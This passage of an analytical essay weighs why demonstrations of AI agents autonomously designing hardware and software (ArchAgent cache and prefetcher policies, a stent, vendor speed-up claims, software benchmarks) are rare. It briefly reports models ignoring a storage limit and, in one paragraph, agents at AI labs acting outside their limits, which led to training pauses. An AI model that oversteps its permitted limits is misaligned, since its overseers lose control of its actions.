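- chosen the workloads and the measure of speed;
- built a system to spread the simulations over many machines and restart the ones that crashed.

The researchers also checked the final candidates by hand, because the models sometimes ignored the storage limit or proposed hardware that nobody could build. They turned on one policy's mechanisms one at a time to find out which ones helped.

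The result is good but easy to overrate. The starting policy did badly on Google's workloads, and ArchAgent replaced it with something close to SHiP, an older policy that the researchers had named in their prompts. On a standard set of programs that experts had worked on for years, ArchAgent gained 0.9 points after 18 days. The paper calls this three to five times faster than human development, but that comparison relies on estimates from the creators of the earlier policies, and the 18 days cover the search but apparently not the time spent building the system.

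The stent needed similar preparation. The agent's tools and the rules of the run were reused for the plate with a hole, but the plate needed its own parametrisation, simulation, summary of results and objective.

The effort needed to set up a problem supports both explanations. It reduces the number of projects people start, which fits the proof explanation. But setting up a problem is itself engineering, and an agent that could do it reliably would remove most of that effort. In the metal-bar experiment, most models managed to set up a very simple problem, but the weakest did not.

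Agents are also taking over some of the preparation. Gupta, Jain and colleagues relied on prompts and manual checks to enforce the storage limit, because working out a policy's size from its code was too hard to automate. Six months later, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had the model keep a running count of the storage its design used. The evaluator rejected any design over the limit, though people still checked the final count.

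A fair test would give an agent only the requirement and have it build the evaluator. Engineers would separately build another and keep it hidden from the agent. If the two evaluators ranked a varied set of designs in much the same order, that would suggest people do the set-up mostly out of habit or caution. If the agent's evaluator often passed designs that the engineers' evaluator rejected, the better explanation would be that agents lack the ability to do it.

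Competitions also help test why demonstrations are rare, because the organisers have already provided an evaluator and the entrants a human baseline. ArchAgent v2 took on the task from a 2026 championship for prefetchers, which predict what data a processor will need and load it early. Within two months of search, it produced a design that beat the winning human entry by 0.3% under the same rules, on workloads it had not trained on. The margin is small and comes from one design, and nobody ran a best-of-*n* comparison. The result is still some evidence that demonstrations are rare because the ability is hard to prove, since the agent did well on a problem where others had already supplied most of what a proof needs.

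### Goals that change when someone tries to meet them

A competition also defines what counts as better, which is often the hardest thing to settle in ordinary design. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, chip design researcher Igor Markov gives the example of someone asking a model for the best AI chip without defining "best". He says the model will produce something, and the person will then play "whack-a-mole" with the faults.

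In early trials of the stent task, GPT-6 Astra received a description of the part and had to propose a better one. Of the three answers it wrote knowing the part was a stent, two made the stent longer. A longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage when it opens, even if it loses just as many millimetres, so Starostina and colleagues set the limit on shortening in millimetres. They state that their limits are engineering choices, not medical criteria, and that shortening is reported in regulatory testing without a pass mark. People had to decide how much shortening was acceptable, which no simulation could determine.

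The specification was frozen before the clean run began, so this part of the work was already over. That was necessary for a fair comparison, but it means such a run cannot show whether an agent would have noticed the problem with percentages or asked a surgeon how much shortening matters.

Unclear goals therefore explain why demonstrations of claim 3 are so scarce, but not whether agents lack the ability or have it and haven't been tested. To find out more, researchers could give agents and engineers the same vague request and let both question the customer. Other engineers would then judge the resulting specifications without knowing who wrote them. If they rated the agents' specifications as highly as the engineers', that would suggest that agents have the ability and only the demonstrations are missing.

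### Who would pay to remove the person?

Companies that use agents want a better or cheaper chip to sell, and a team of engineers and agents is usually the quickest way to get one. If an engineer can rescue a failing run with a ten-minute hint, forbidding the hint wastes money, even though it would make the run a cleaner test of what the agent can do unsupervised.

Sagar Karandikar of Berkeley, who worked on both versions of ArchAgent, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance." He said people come up with new ideas and guide the language model, which does much of the finer development.

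The second version shows how valuable that guidance can be. A processor has three levels of cache, and the original ArchAgent made little progress when it had to design prefetchers for all of them at once. Gonzalez and colleagues divided the search into stages. The system first designed a prefetcher for the level nearest the processor. When the gains levelled off, the researchers froze the best design and moved on to the next level. Later stages improved all three together, and the last one added the slow simulations with several cores, where the gains remained small. People decided how to divide the problem, which is a central part of claim 2, and their decision helped produce a design that beat the champion. Google had no commercial reason to keep waiting for the agent to find this approach itself.

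Vendors of chip software have a reason to advertise autonomy, but not to measure it in a way that outsiders can compare. All the speed-up figures that Tom's Hardware collected in 2026 come from the vendors or their customers.

| Source | Claimed speed-up | Work measured | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times | One round of RTL validation | A typical five-week loop |
| Altera, a Cadence customer | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | None |
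| Synopsys, March | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | From specification to verified RTL | A team effort of four to six months |
| Synopsys, July | Up to 50 times | Time to validated RTL | Its own tools without agents |
| Siemens | More than 10 times | Characterising a library of circuit components | None |
| Empyrean | 4 times | One layout task | Four weeks |

The two figures from Synopsys look contradictory, but both could be true. If validation takes a share *f* of the whole job and becomes 50 times faster while nothing else changes, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

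1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/50).

This equals 2 when *f* is about 51%. The company may also have improved its agents between March and July. A reader who sees only "50 times" could easily imagine a six-month project taking a few days, when it might still take three months. Synopsys named AMD as an evaluator in July, but AMD has published an endorsement, not an analysis.

People still control the approval points, but that does not show whether the agents could work alone. A mistake in a finished layout is very expensive, so cautious companies would keep people approving the work whether the agents were excellent or often failed.

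Companies' own records could show whether convincing demonstrations are rare because AI agents lack the ability or because the ability is hard to prove. A company could count how often its engineers change or reject what an agent submits, then test a random sample of the rejected designs to see whether the engineers were right. If engineers approve nearly everything unchanged and the chips work, their review is mostly a safeguard, and the difficulty lies in proving the ability. Frequent corrections that turn out to be justified would suggest that the agents lack it. This analysis would cost far less than a new experiment, but a vendor has little to gain from publishing a poor result.

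Permission became another obstacle in 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their limits. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Such pauses reduce the number of long unattended runs, which fits the proof explanation. But staying within limits is also part of the ability to work unsupervised. If demonstrations remain rare even in sealed simulators, where an agent can do little harm, permission is not the main cause.

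### Are they rare in software?

A critic could object that these demonstrations are now common and look rare only by an unusually strict standard. Agents repair real software faults every day, and researchers score the repairs with tests the agents never saw. OWE-Bench alone adds 2,912 attempts at engineering tasks, the agent itself decided to end most of them, and hardly any human engineer has a comparable record.

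The objection is largely right about claim 1. Software has plenty of examples that meet a looser standard, which requires a hidden test, a report of every run and no intervention. These examples often lack a comparison with best-of-*n*, but in software one is usually easy to add.

The many successes in software are also the best available evidence that convincing demonstrations are rare because proof takes so much work. Software avoids most of the obstacles that hold back hardware, since test suites already exist, a test may take seconds, and nobody has to wait for a factory. Successes became common where proof took little work, whereas easy testing would have produced mostly failures if the main problem were that agents cannot revise a design by themselves. Even within software, successes become rarer as proof takes more work, and METR has few tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more.

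But cheap tests also reveal failures. Even the best models fell well short of full marks on OWE-Bench and SlopCodeBench. Both benchmarks are meant to be hard, so these scores are weak evidence about routine work. Still, they are a reason not to assume that AI systems would succeed in every case where a demonstration is missing.

Outside software, the strict standard is only part of the reason convincing demonstrations are rare. Nobody has manufactured the agent's stent, VerCore or Redwood, so all three would fail even a loose standard that required a working object.

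Software supports the proof explanation much less for claims 2 and 3. When Carlini's agents got stuck on Linux, they had plenty of tests that were easy to run, but Carlini still had to find a way to divide the work. OWE-Bench's agents could stop whenever they chose, and they misjudged how good their designs were. A shortage of proof can't explain either result, because in both cases the researchers had the evidence and it showed that the agents fell short.
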